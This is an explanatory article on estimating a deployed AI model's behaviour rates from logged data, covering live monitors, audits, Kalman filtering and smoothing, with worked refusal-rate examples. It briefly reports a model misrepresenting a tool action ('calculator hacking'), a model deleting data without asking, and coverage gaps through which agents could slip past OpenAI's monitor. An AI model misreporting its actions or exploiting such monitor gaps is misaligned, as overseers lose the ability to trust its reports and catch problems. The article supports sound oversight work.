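# Online and offline estimation of a deployed AI model's behaviour from logged data

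## What is estimated about a deployed model, and from what records?

Online and offline estimation of a deployed AI model's behaviour uses records of the model's use to estimate how often it does some specified thing and whether that frequency is changing. A deployed model is one in use by the public or by a company's own staff. Its operator normally keeps a log of users' requests, the model's answers, the steps it took along the way and the settings it ran under. Online estimation happens while the log is still growing. A live monitor updates its estimate or raises an alarm as records arrive, using only the records received so far. Offline estimation happens later, in a retrospective audit, so an analyst studying the model's behaviour on 10 March can also use records added after that date.

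Estimating how often a deployed model fails on the prompts people actually send requires the log. Developers also run static tests before release, but these measure the failure rate on a fixed set of chosen prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static tests separately from monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

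### What a log holds

The main part of a chatbot's log is the conversation. The log also contains the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, the time, the model version and the settings that control how random the output is. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, has a longer log because it also includes each tool call and its result.

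*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and sorts what operators can monitor into five layers: the preparation of input data, the model's step from input to output, the agent's planning and tool use, the servers, and the application where people use the result. The agent layer is included because a final answer can look good even when the agent got stuck in a loop or took an unsafe action along the way. None of the 94 sources covers the whole system. This matters because a fault in a layer nobody logs will show up as odd behaviour elsewhere and is easily blamed on the model.

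### The behaviour rate, and four things that move it

A behaviour rate is the share of interactions at a given time in which the model does a specified thing, such as refusing a request or deceiving the user. Somebody or something has to decide whether a given interaction shows the behaviour. This judge may be a person, a small classifier or another language model. Give each interaction i on day t a label J(i), which is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and 0 if not. With n interactions that day, the measured rate is

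r(t) = ( J(1) + J(2) + … + J(n) ) / n

which matches the true rate only so far as the judge is right.

The definition leaves open which behaviour to count and what unit to count it in, and both choices change the estimated rate. The behaviour has to be narrow enough to label. OpenAI, for example, tracks "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. If an agent run of a hundred messages contains one bad message, the rate is 1% when the unit is the message and 100% when the unit is the run.

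Now suppose the measured rate goes up. The natural reading is that the model has changed, and it may have: the operator may have installed a new version. But the traffic may have changed instead, or the software and settings around the model, or the judge. To see how traffic alone can do it, split the day's requests into types. The overall rate is each type's share of the traffic times the rate within that type, added up:

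r(t) = w₁(t) q₁(t) + w₂(t) q₂(t) + …

Here the w's are the shares and the q's are the rates within types. In an invented example, a chatbot receives only two types of request, coding and medical, and the behaviour of interest is refusal.

| | Coding: share of traffic, refusal rate | Medical: share of traffic, refusal rate | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Monday | 90%, 1% | 10%, 6% | 1.5% |
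| Second Monday, only the traffic has moved | 70%, 1% | 30%, 6% | 2.5% |
| Third Monday, traffic as on the second, model updated | 70%, 1% | 30%, 3% | 1.6% |

Between the first and second Mondays the refusal rate rises by two thirds, although the model treats each type of request as before. By the third Monday an update has halved the refusal rate on medical questions, yet the overall rate is close to its first-Monday level. An analyst can correct for the change in traffic by holding each type of request at its first-Monday share, which gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2% for the updated model against 1.5% for the old one. This correction works only if the types capture the differences between requests that affect refusals. If the medical questions themselves have become more alarming, a change in the medical refusal rate could still come from the traffic rather than the model.

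The surrounding software can change the rate just as easily. If an operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to send medical questions to a doctor, refusals will jump even though the model and traffic are the same. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) provides some evidence on how much the surroundings matter. The company took about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, removed the old model's reply, had a newer model write a replacement, and used the results to forecast how often 20 undesired behaviours would occur once the newer model was live. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

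OpenAI then measured two sources of error separately: the imitation of the environment and its tools, and the change in users' prompts over time. To test the imitation, it simulated the deployment of a model that was already deployed, using the same prompts, so a gap between the simulated and real rates suggested that the imitation was at fault. To test the change in prompts, it compared forecasts made from earlier prompts with forecasts made from the prompts users sent after release. The imitation caused much of the error, especially among the worst errors. Because the test compared production with an imitation of it, we can't infer how often real changes to production software shift a rate. The result does suggest that one model, given the same prompts, can show quite different rates when the tools around it respond differently.

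The measured rate also depends on the judge. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of logged conversations, using human experts' labels as the standard. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating how serious they were. An operator who replaces an older judge with a newer one should therefore expect the measured rate to change, even if nothing else does. A live monitor can't avoid this because its past labels came from the old judge, but an auditor can run a single judge over the entire stored log to put every month on the same scale.

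### Prediction, filtering and smoothing

The true behaviour rate is hidden, and the log gives only noisy evidence about it. Engineers have long dealt with problems of this shape. A GPS receiver, for example, has to work out a position it cannot observe from the arrival times of satellite signals. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, describe the general set-up, which carries over directly. Write x(t) for the hidden state on day t, here the true behaviour rate, and y(t) for that day's evidence, say 37 flagged conversations in a sample of 2,000. The model of the problem then has three ingredients:

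- a starting distribution p(x(0)), for what one believes about the rate before any data;
- a dynamic model p(x(t) | x(t−1)), for how the rate tends to move from one day to the next;
- a measurement model p(y(t) | x(t)), for what evidence a given true rate tends to produce.

The vertical bar means "given". The dynamic model contains the assumptions about how fast behaviour can change.

Särkkä and Svensson distinguish three kinds of estimate by the data each one conditions on. Writing y(1:t) for all the evidence from day 1 to day t, and T for the last day in the log, they are:

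- Prediction: p(x(t+h) | y(1:t)), the state h days ahead, given the evidence up to now.
- Filtering: p(x(t) | y(1:t)), the state now, given the evidence up to now.
- Smoothing: p(x(t) | y(1:T)) with T later than t, a past state, given evidence from before and after it.

Suppose the flagged share jumps on 10 March. A filter estimates that day's rate the same evening from the records so far, and the jump could still be due to chance. A smoother run on 31 March estimates the same rate with three more weeks of records. Chance becomes a less plausible explanation if the share stayed high, and a more plausible one if it dropped back the next day. Prediction estimates a future rate, such as the rate on 17 March from records up to 10 March. OpenAI's simulated deployments are predictions of this kind, but they are harder because the model itself changes between the last record and the date in question.

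A filter also suits live work because its computation per step stays constant however long the log gets. It carries forward only its latest distribution, using the dynamic model to turn yesterday's estimate into a forecast for today and then correcting that forecast with today's evidence. Recomputing the whole history after every new record gets slower as the log grows, until no computer can keep up.

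Signal engineers call an estimate for time t causal if it uses only data up to t, and noncausal if it also uses data from after t. Filtering is therefore causal and smoothing is noncausal. The terms are confusing because they refer only to timing, while people who run models also care about cause and effect, such as whether Tuesday's update made the model refuse more. A live monitor can produce a causal estimate of the refusal rate every minute without showing why the rate rose, and an analyst studying the cause of the rise may well rely on a noncausal estimate. Even Särkkä and Svensson use "causal" in its everyday sense when they describe how a true parameter gives rise to a noisy measurement.

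### Three working speeds

Operators examine a model's behaviour before an action runs, within minutes or hours after it, and weeks or months later.

Checks before an action are the fastest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many controls on AI assistants work this way, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But every step of a long job can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For models that work alone for hours or days, OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the run as it unfolds and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to let it continue. The monitor's estimate is causal, meaning that it uses only the run so far. If the monitor misses a problem, the action goes ahead, while a false alarm halts somebody's work. OpenAI says it made the first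 version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it since to reduce needless interruptions.

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is an example of review within minutes or hours. In March 2026 the company reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the user or the company intended. The judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, which received everything the agent saw, every tool call, and the agent's written reasoning. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI's researchers also said that they used several monitors on each run, including older models, which partly addresses the concern that a model might judge models like itself too leniently.

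A monitor like this is live on the scale of days, but it reads whole conversations after they end. When it judges a command from the middle of a run, it also uses the later commands and whatever the agent wrote about them. The monitor is therefore smoothing, with a short delay, on the scale of single actions, and filtering on the scale of days. Whether an estimate counts as causal depends on whether "time t" refers to an action or a day.

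Even 99.9% coverage can leave the rate of a rare behaviour uncertain. Suppose a monitor sees a share c of the traffic and finds a behaviour at rate r in that share. Ignoring the judge's errors, the true overall rate lies between c × r and c × r + (1 − c), depending on what happened in the unseen traffic. With c = 99.9% and r = 1%, the range is 0.999% to 1.099%, which is tight enough for most purposes. For a behaviour found once in 100,000 interactions, the same coverage allows a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. These are worst cases, but the unseen traffic is hardly a random sample. OpenAI said its gap came mainly from bespoke and local set-ups, where an agent might well behave differently.

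An estimate also depends on how much of the traffic the monitor covers. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators who examined the system that summer put its coverage at 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 75% to 94% of all agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models. They also noted that the monitor ran only after an agent handed control back to its user. If a monitor covers 75% of traffic and finds a behaviour in 1% of what it covers, the rate across all traffic could be anywhere from 0.75% to nearly 26%. Few monitors get even this much scrutiny. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live production.

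OpenAI has since rebuilt the monitor. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published in late October, describes a layered system that starts with activation probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal signals), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The new monitor is probably better, but because it differs from the old one, flag counts from November and March are not comparable unless somebody rescores the old records with it.

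Audits are the slowest work. They take place weeks or months later, when it is too late to intervene, and aim to learn what happened. In Sheahan's study, AI judges searched stored ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, considered whether the model had caused this, and grouped the problems they found into themes. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. This signal is available only in hindsight, because it comes from what the user wrote after the model's mistake.

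In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. The model wrote code that deleted entire rows, without a backup and without asking which the user meant. The user ran it, then reported that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the error would have been hard to detect without that last message. A monitor that reads whole conversations within the hour would also have had the message, provided the user complained before the review.

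## How much does hindsight improve an estimate?

In the case of the deleted spreadsheet rows, hindsight supplied a fact that no earlier estimate could have used. The benefit is usually smaller for a behaviour rate, and we can calculate it exactly under a simple model of how the rate changes.

### A rate that drifts

Suppose the true rate moves a little every night, up or down at random, and one night's move gives no clue to the next. This is a random walk, and Särkkä and Svensson use it as their first worked example of filtering. With x(t) again for the true rate, and y(t) for the measured one, the model is

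x(t) = x(t−1) + drift, where the drift averages zero and has variance q

y(t) = x(t) + sampling error, where the error averages zero and has variance r

Both the drift and the error follow a bell curve. Variance is the average squared size of a quantity, so its square root gives a typical size in ordinary units. (The letters q and r stood for rates in earlier formulas. From here on they are variances.)

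Suppose a chatbot refuses about 2% of requests, and a judge labels a random sample of 10,000 conversations a day. The sampling variance of a share p measured on n conversations is p(1 − p)/n, which gives a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. If the true rate is 2.00%, the measured rate will fall between 1.86% and 2.14% on about two days in three. Suppose also that the true rate moves up or down at random by a typical 0.05 points a day, or about 0.27 points over a month. In squared percentage points, the sampling variance r is then 0.0196 and the daily drift variance q is 0.0025.

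The value of r leaves out the judge's mistakes. It also treats the conversations as independent, so if a few heavy users supply many of the refusals, the real sampling error is larger.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, computes the filtering estimate exactly for models of this kind. The distribution it carries from one day to the next is fully described by two numbers, the current estimate m and the variance F of its error.

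Overnight the estimate stays where it was, because the drift is as likely to go up as down, but the uncertainty grows to

P = F + q

When the day's measured rate y arrives, an update moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

K = P / (P + r)

new m = old m + K × (y − old m)

new F = P − P² / (P + r)

The gain K sets how far the estimate moves toward the day's data. It is close to 1 when the old estimate is poor compared with the data, and close to 0 when the data are noisy.

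In the example, K settles at 0.30. If the estimate on 9 March was 2.00% and the judge flags 230 of the 10,000 conversations on 10 March, a measured rate of 2.30%, the estimate rises to 2.09%. The filter in effect treats the remaining 0.21 percentage points as chance variation until more evidence arrives.

None of the variances depends on what the judge finds, only on q and r, so as long as those stay fixed the variances settle to constant values. In the example this takes about a week. To find the constants, put F = P − q into the update formula. That gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

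P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

F = P − q

P is 0.00836 and F is 0.00586, so the typical error is 0.091 points before the day's records come in and 0.077 points after. The latter is already much smaller than the 0.14-point error of a single day's count, because the filter also draws on earlier days. To match it using one day alone, the judge would have to label about 33,000 conversations.

### The backward pass

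The usual way to add hindsight comes from Rauch, Tung and Striebel (1965), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Linear Dynamic Systems*. Their smoother first runs the Kalman filter from the start of the log to the end, storing each day's m and F. It then works backwards from the last day, correcting each estimate in the light of the day after it:

G = F / P

smoothed m(t) = m(t) + G × (smoothed m(t+1) − m(t))

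S(t) = F + G² × (S(t+1) − P)

S is the variance of the smoothed estimate's error. In the second line, m(t) appears inside the bracket because it was also the filter's forecast for the next day. The bracket is therefore the difference between the best current estimate of the next day's rate and that forecast. Some of this difference comes from overnight drift, which doesn't affect day t. The rest comes from an error in the estimate for day t, and G is the share attributed to that error. In the example, G is 0.70.

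Suppose the measured rate on 11 March is 2.25%. The filter's estimate for that day is 2.14%, and one step of the backward pass raises the estimate for 10 March from 2.09% to 2.12%. If the measured rate had dropped to 1.95%, the same step would have lowered the estimate for 10 March to 2.06%. Each further day of records changes the 10 March estimate again, by less and less.

Well inside a long log, S(t) and S(t+1) are equal, and solving the third line gives

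S = FP / (F + P)

This is the same as 1/S = 1/F + 1/P, the rule for combining two independent estimates of one quantity. The rule applies because the smoothed estimate can also be computed by running one filter forwards through the log and another backwards, then combining the two, as *Kalman smoothing and block tridiagonal systems* (2013) describes. In the random-walk model, the forward filter estimates day t with variance F. The backward filter uses only the days after t, so its estimate for day t includes the uncertainty from one night of drift and has variance P.

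For the refusal rate, S is 0.00345, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.059 percentage points, compared with 0.077 for the live filter. A single day's count would need about 57,000 judged conversations to reach the 0.059-point error.

Hindsight does not improve the estimate for the newest day. The backward pass starts from that day's filtered estimate and has no later records to correct it with, so S equals F on that day. A chart of smoothed rates is therefore least accurate at its right-hand end, where most people look first.

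### Why the gain is limited

Dividing S by F gives P / (F + P). Since P is always larger than F, this ratio is more than one half, so in the random-walk model hindsight removes less than half of the filter's error variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it can fall by at most 29%.

The limit corresponds to a rate that drifts very slowly compared with the sampling noise. The days after 10 March are then almost as informative as the days up to it, so hindsight roughly doubles the evidence and halves the variance. If the rate drifts fast, the neighbouring days provide little information about 10 March, and both estimates rely mainly on that day's count. The table keeps the sampling error at 0.14 and varies the drift. All errors are in percentage points.

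| Typical daily drift | Live error | Error with full hindsight | Fall in variance | Share of that fall after one day's wait | After three days' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 48% | 13% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 41% | 51% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 21% | 93% | over 99% |

Hindsight can improve an estimate more in other models. Särkkä and Svensson simulate a swinging pendulum and estimate its angle from noisy readings of its horizontal position. A standard live filter had a typical error of 0.17, while the matching smoother had a typical error of 0.06. The pendulum's velocity is also hidden, and later readings help to show which way it was moving. A refusal rate that climbs steadily while an operator rolls out a new version over a month would be more like the pendulum than the random walk, so an auditor could expect hindsight to help more than the table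 suggests.

### Waiting a few days

An operator doesn't have to choose between tonight's estimate and one made at the end of the quarter. A fixed-lag smoother revises each day's estimate for a set number of days and then leaves it alone. In the random-walk model, a lag of L days captures a share

1 − G^(2L)

of the variance that full hindsight would remove. For the refusal rate, one day's wait captures about 51% and brings the typical error down from 0.077 to 0.068 points. Three days capture about 88%, for an error of 0.061, and a week captures 99%. An operator could thus raise alarms from the live filter and report the rate three days late, with very little to gain from waiting longer.

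The right lag depends on the drift, as the last two columns of the table show. At a drift of 0.01 points a day, a three-day lag captures only about a third of the available gain, and reaching 88% takes about two weeks. In *An Adaptive Online Smoother with Closed-Form Solutions and Information-Theoretic Lag Selection*, Andreou, Chen and Li (2026) study turbulent systems, such as ocean currents, in which the useful lag keeps changing. They argue that a fixed lag tends to waste storage if it is too long or leave a large bias if it is too short. Their smoother adjusts the lag as it runs, according to how much each new observation reduces the uncertainty about past states. Storage hardly matters for one refusal rate a day, so the main drawback of a long lag is the delay. Their point about the changing lag still applies, since a lag that suits a quiet month may not suit the weeks after a major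 update.

### When more data makes the estimate worse

It may seem obvious that extra records can only help. Under a correct model they do help on average, and the reason is a general rule of probability, the law of total variance. With x for the true rate on some past day, it runs

Var(x | records so far) = average of Var(x | all records) + variance of the revised estimate

The left side is the current uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that will remain once the later records are in, and the second is the variance of the estimate those records will produce. Because a variance can't be negative, the remaining uncertainty can't on average exceed the current uncertainty. This result doesn't assume normal distributions or random walks.

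The same rule implies that the revisions should have variance F − S, so a typical revision to the refusal rate should be 0.049 points.

Hindsight improves an estimate only on average. A run of unlucky samples on later days can pull a good estimate away from the truth. In the refusal example, the smoothed estimate is further from the true rate than the live estimate on about 37% of days, and nobody can tell which days those are.

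All of this assumes that the model is right. Suppose instead that the measured rate stands at 2% up to 9 March and at 3% from 10 March on, while the filter and smoother still assume a drift of 0.05 points a day. Leaving out chance variation, they give:

| | Measured rate | Filter | Smoother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.29% |
| 9 March | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.41% |
| 10 March | 3.00% | 2.30% | 2.59% |
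| 11 March | 3.00% | 2.51% | 2.71% |
| 12 March | 3.00% | 2.66% | 2.80% |

A random walk with such small steps almost never moves a whole point overnight, so the smoother turns the jump into a slope that begins days before the actual change.

How much harm this does depends on what caused the jump. If the operator installed a new version on 10 March and refusals really did rise to 3%, the smoother is closer to the truth from that day on, but it also blames the old version for some of the new version's refusals. An auditor asking whether the trouble began before the update would get the wrong answer from the smoother and the right one from the filter. (Methods for dating a sudden change avoid this by building the jump into the model.)

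Now suppose the operator replaced the judge on 10 March, and the true rate stayed at 2% throughout. The smoother's estimates are then further from the true rate than the filter's on all five days, because the smoother has used more of the bad measurements. Running one judge over the whole log before smoothing would remove the problem.

Teichner, Meir and Eytan (2022), in *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data*, calculated how wrong the measurements can be before smoothing loses its guaranteed advantage. They assumed an adversary who knows the whole system and distorts the measurements in the way that most harms smoothing, subject to a limit on the average squared distortion. In their small simulated system, smoothing kept its guaranteed advantage as long as that average stayed below 25% of the variance of the random noise driving the system.

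Distortions not designed to do harm did much less damage. The three researchers also tried one about 12 times as large as the driving noise. The smoother's mean squared error rose from 0.92 to 1.17, and the filter's from 1.86 to 2.54. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of smoothing, because their "filter" estimates each state before that moment's measurement arrives. In the notation used here, they compare S with P rather than with F. Still, a crude model is not in itself a reason to give up on hindsight. An error that runs in one direction for many days, such as one caused by a stricter judge, is a more serious danger.

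### Training a live filter on hindsight

A smoothed history can also improve later live estimates. Teichner and colleagues propose running a smoother, built on an imperfect model, over stored measurements that include no record of the true states. They then train a new live filter to reproduce each smoothed value from only the measurements up to that time. Because the filter learns which patterns in the raw data tend to come before a given smoothed value, it can pick up early signs that the imperfect model leaves out.

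In the simulation with distorted measurements, the trained filter had a mean squared error of 2.14, against 2.54 for the Kalman filter. When the Kalman filter's model was accurate, both had an error of 1.86. In that case the Kalman filter was already as accurate as past data allow, and hindsight can't improve a live filter beyond that limit.

The same researchers tried the method on motion data from smartphones, to recognise whether the wearer was sitting, standing, walking, cycling or using stairs. Different phones have different sensors, so a filter trained on one model of phone does worse on another. Two seconds after a change of activity, the two worst filters gave the correct activity average probabilities of 40% and 44%. The smoothers trained on the same phones gave it 58% and 62%. Filters trained to copy those smoothers then did better than the original filters.

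An AI operator could train a live monitor on labels that an audit assigned using the whole conversation. In the spreadsheet case, a judge that has read the user's complaint can label the model's earlier reply as a mistake, and the monitor can then train on that reply without seeing the complaint. This works only if the earlier text contains some clue, such as an ambiguous request to delete something.

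The hindsight labels also have to be better than the live ones. If a smoother has spread a sudden change backwards, a filter trained on its output will be fitted to detect the change in data from days that contain no sign of it. Teichner and colleagues recommend smoothing over only a limited window if the model of how the state changes may be wrong, because records from much later are then unreliable evidence about the moment being estimated.

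### What happened to economists' live estimates

Economists have long kept both the live and the revised versions of their estimates, so they can check how much hindsight changes them. One of the best-studied cases is the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its long-run trend. Nobody can observe the trend directly, and central banks want to know the gap in time to set interest rates.

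*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001; journal version 2002) uses eight methods to estimate the US output gap. It estimates the gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997 using only the statistics available at the time, then compares these live estimates with ones made from the data as they stood in early 2000.

The typical revision ranged from 1.8% to 5.1% of output, depending on the method. For six of the eight methods, it was larger than the typical swing in the final estimate of the gap. For five methods, the live and final estimates had opposite signs in more than 40% of quarters, meaning one put the economy above its trend and the other below. Even for the best method on this measure, the signs differed in 22% of quarters. The errors faded slowly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. Around the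 peaks before recessions, every method's live estimate was too low on average, by 0.7 to 5.4 points.

Four of the methods used a Kalman filter for live estimates and a smoother for final ones. For these, Orphanides and van Norden separated three sources of revision: smoothing itself, which uses later quarters with the model's parameters held fixed; new estimates of the parameters; and corrections to the published statistics. The figures below are typical revision sizes in percent of output. They don't add up across a row because revisions from different sources can partly cancel or reinforce each other.

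| Method | Total revision | Smoothing | New parameter estimates | Corrected statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.14 |
| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Gerlach-Smets | 2.17 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

Only the smoothing column corresponds to the gain calculated for the refusal rate, because that calculation treated q and r as known and the log as fixed. In three of the four methods, new parameter estimates changed the gap more than smoothing did.

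An AI operator faces the same difficulty with q. Changes in the measured rate from one day to the next have variance q + 2r, and in the refusal example q makes up only 6% of that. A hundred days of records leave the total uncertain by about 17%, so the daily changes alone can't show whether the rate drifts. Comparing days a fortnight apart works better, because the drift accumulates and the sampling error doesn't, but estimating q well still takes a long log. An estimate of the live error that ignores the uncertainty in q will be too low.

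The two economists also checked whether the revisions were as large as each model predicted. The variance of the revisions should equal the filter's variance minus the smoother's, with an allowance for uncertain parameters. For the Harvey-Clark method, the typical revision was 1.82, close to the predicted 1.75. For Watson's it was 2.79 against a predicted 1.88, and for Kuttner's 3.98 against 1.32, and these two gaps were far too large to be due to chance. When the economists tested the smoothing step alone, the revisions for Watson's and Kuttner's methods were no longer larger than predicted. The theory of smoothing therefore held up reasonably well, and the unexpectedly large revisions came from what the theory assumes to be correct.

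An operator could run the same check on a behaviour rate. If revisions to the refusal rate are typically 0.1 points when the model predicts 0.049, something is wrong with the assumed drift, the assumed noise or the judge. To run this check, the operator must store each day's live estimate instead of overwriting it with the smoothed one.

We can learn little about AI logs from the economists' percentages themselves, because separating a trend from a business cycle is harder than tracking a single rate. Statistical agencies also correct their old figures, whereas a log's contents stay fixed even if a new judge relabels them.

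Final estimates contain errors too, so Orphanides and van Norden treat the size of the revisions as a lower bound on the error in the live estimates. The size of the revisions also depends on which estimates count as final. In 2016 Edge and Rudd found that the Federal Reserve's live estimates of the output gap had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* repeats the comparison with a final series that includes revisions made in response to the global financial crisis, and most of the improvement disappears. The revisions were still as large as the gap. In the random-walk example, an estimate of the refusal rate barely changes after a week, but the Federal Reserve was still revising some of its estimates many years later because the crisis had changed its view of the trend.

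## What does the assumption of stationarity buy, and what does it cost when it fails?

An analyst who averages three months of refusals to estimate a model's refusal rate assumes that the rate was constant over that period. The formal version of this assumption is stationarity, which means that the statistical properties of the records do not change over time.

A 90-day average estimates the average rate over those 90 days whether or not the rate was steady. If the rate was steady, the average also estimates the rate on any single day, much more accurately than that day's records alone. With a judge labelling 10,000 conversations a day, the typical error falls from 0.14 percentage points for one day's records to 0.015 for the 90-day average. If the rate stays steady after the log ends, the average also estimates the model's current rate.

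### Strict stationarity, weak stationarity and ergodicity

Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Random Processes*, call a process strictly stationary if shifting all the times by the same amount leaves every joint distribution unchanged. The refusal rates on a Monday, Tuesday and Friday in March would then follow the same joint distribution as those on the matching days in June. Weak stationarity requires only that the mean stay constant and the correlation between two days depend on nothing but the gap between them. This is enough for averages and other weighted sums, because their mean squared error depends only on means and correlations.

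A stationary rate can still change from night to night. Suppose the refusal rate drifts by a typical 0.05 points a night, as in the random-walk example, but also moves 5% of the way back to 2% each night. It then fluctuates around 2%, at a typical distance of 0.16 points. As an estimate of the long-run 2%, a 90-day average has a typical error of about 0.09 points, more than six times the 0.015 points for a constant rate. The error is larger because high days tend to follow high days, so 90 days contain only a few independent swings.

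Using the average over a long record to estimate the underlying mean also requires ergodicity. Roughly, *Stationary Stochastic Processes* defines a process as ergodic if its properties over time match its properties across all the records it might have produced. Engineers often simply assume this. In Oppenheim and Verghese's example of how it can fail, someone picks a battery at random from a warehouse of batteries with different voltages. The battery's voltage never changes, so the process is stationary, but measuring that one battery for a year won't reveal the warehouse average.

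Suppose a developer trains the same model ten times from different random starting points, gets refusal rates between 1% and 3%, and deploys one copy at random. The deployed copy's log can show that it refuses 1.4% of requests, but no amount of logging will reveal the average rate across all ten. That doesn't matter to an operator who cares only about the deployed copy, but it does matter to a regulator who wants to use the log to judge the training method.

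One way to estimate behaviour at a single moment, without averaging over time, is to run the same prompt many times. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) does this, using a fresh session for each run and counting how often each answer appears. The model has to stay the same only while the runs last. But the result holds only for that model, prompt and configuration, whereas a log covers whatever users asked.

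### Wiener's filter

Norbert Wiener's filter, from the 1940s, relies on stationarity to estimate a hidden signal from noisy measurements. It takes a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend only on how far each measurement is in time from the moment being estimated. Using the same weights throughout the record makes sense only if the statistics of the signal and noise don't change.

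The calculation treats the measured rate as a mixture of slow and fast swings around its long-run average. Write A(f) for the power, or average squared size, of the true rate's swings at frequency f, and B(f) for the power of the sampling noise. If the noise is unrelated to the true rate, the best noncausal filter multiplies the swings at each frequency by

H(f) = A(f) / (A(f) + B(f))

as Oppenheim and Verghese show in *Wiener Filtering* (2010). For the rate that wanders around 2%, the filter keeps 98% of the very slowest swings, 57% of those that repeat every 20 days and 3% of those that alternate from one day to the next. The fast swings are nearly all noise.

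The answer is this simple because the analyst can choose H(f) at each frequency separately. A live filter must give zero weight to future records, and this requirement ties its values at different frequencies together. Wiener's solution for the causal case takes four steps:

1. Factor the spectrum of the measurements, A + B, into M × M*. M describes a filter that uses only present and past values, and so does its inverse. M* is M run backwards in time.
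2. Pass the measurements through 1/M. This turns them into a series of uncorrelated surprises, each containing what earlier days could not predict.
3. Work out the best weights on all the surprises, past and future. In terms of frequency, these weights are A/M*.
4. Drop the weights on future surprises.

The result is

H = (1/M) × [A/M*]₊

where the plus sign means that only the weights on the present and past remain.

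The factorisation is necessary because neighbouring measurements contain overlapping information. If the 11 March measurement is not yet available, those from 9 and 10 March should count for more than they do in the noncausal filter, so simply dropping that filter's weights on future measurements would leave the wrong weights on past ones. The surprises contain no overlapping information, so the best weight on each is the same whether or not the others are available. With the surprises scaled to variance 1, the extra error variance of the live estimate is the sum of the squared weights dropped in the last step. In the example, the typical error is 0.059 points with full hindsight and 0.073 live.

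Suppose an update permanently moves the refusal rate to 3%, while both filters still use 2% as the long-run average. Ignoring chance variation, the live filter settles at 2.88% and the noncausal one at 2.98%. More records will not remove either error, because each filter keeps pulling its estimate towards the old average.

### Kalman's law of change

Shimkin notes in *The Wiener Filter* (2016) that the Kalman filter handles the same estimation problem in greater generality, including non-stationary signals. It uses a dynamic model instead of a fixed spectrum. For the rate that wanders around 2%, it gives the same live error of 0.073 once it has settled. But the analyst can also model the rate as a random walk, which has no long-run average to return to. With steps of 0.05 points a night, the walk is typically almost a full point from where it started after a year. A filter built on the random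 walk does reach 3% after the update, though it takes some days.

The random walk still assumes that the variance q of the nightly drift is constant, but Kalman's equations don't require this. An operator who knows that an update went live on 10 March can allow for a typical move of one percentage point that night and 0.05 points on every other night. If the measured rate then jumps from 2% to 3%, the filter's estimate for 10 March is 2.98%, compared with 2.30% with a constant q. The backward pass also spreads almost none of the jump into earlier nights, so its estimate for 9 March is 2.01% instead of 2.41%.

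### Trailing and centred averages

Many operators use neither filter and simply plot a moving average. A trailing average uses the last w days, including today. (The letter w stood for a share of traffic earlier; here it is a number of days.) Its records are on average (w − 1)/2 days old, so if the true rate rises by β points a day, the trailing average is too low by

β(w − 1)/2

If the rate rises by 0.02 points a day, a 28-day trailing average lags it by 13.5 days and so understates the current rate by 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27 points. The average on 31 March is a good estimate of the rate in the middle of March.

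A centred average takes equal numbers of days on either side. Under a steady rise, the low days before cancel the high days after, so there is no lag. A centred 29-day average then has only sampling error, about 0.026 points, but the analyst has to wait two weeks to calculate it. The cancellation fails when the trend changes. If the rise stops suddenly, the centred average for the day it stops is about 0.07 points too low.

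A live monitor can only trade lag against noise. With σ for the sampling error of one day, and w in place of w − 1 to keep the algebra simple, the mean squared error of a trailing average is

σ²/w + β²w²/4

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives w³ = 2σ²/β², so the best window is

w = (2σ²/β²)^(1/3)

With σ = 0.14 and β = 0.02, this comes to 4.6 days. The table uses the exact lag and gives all errors in percentage points.

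| Trailing window | Lag | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 5 days | 0.04 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
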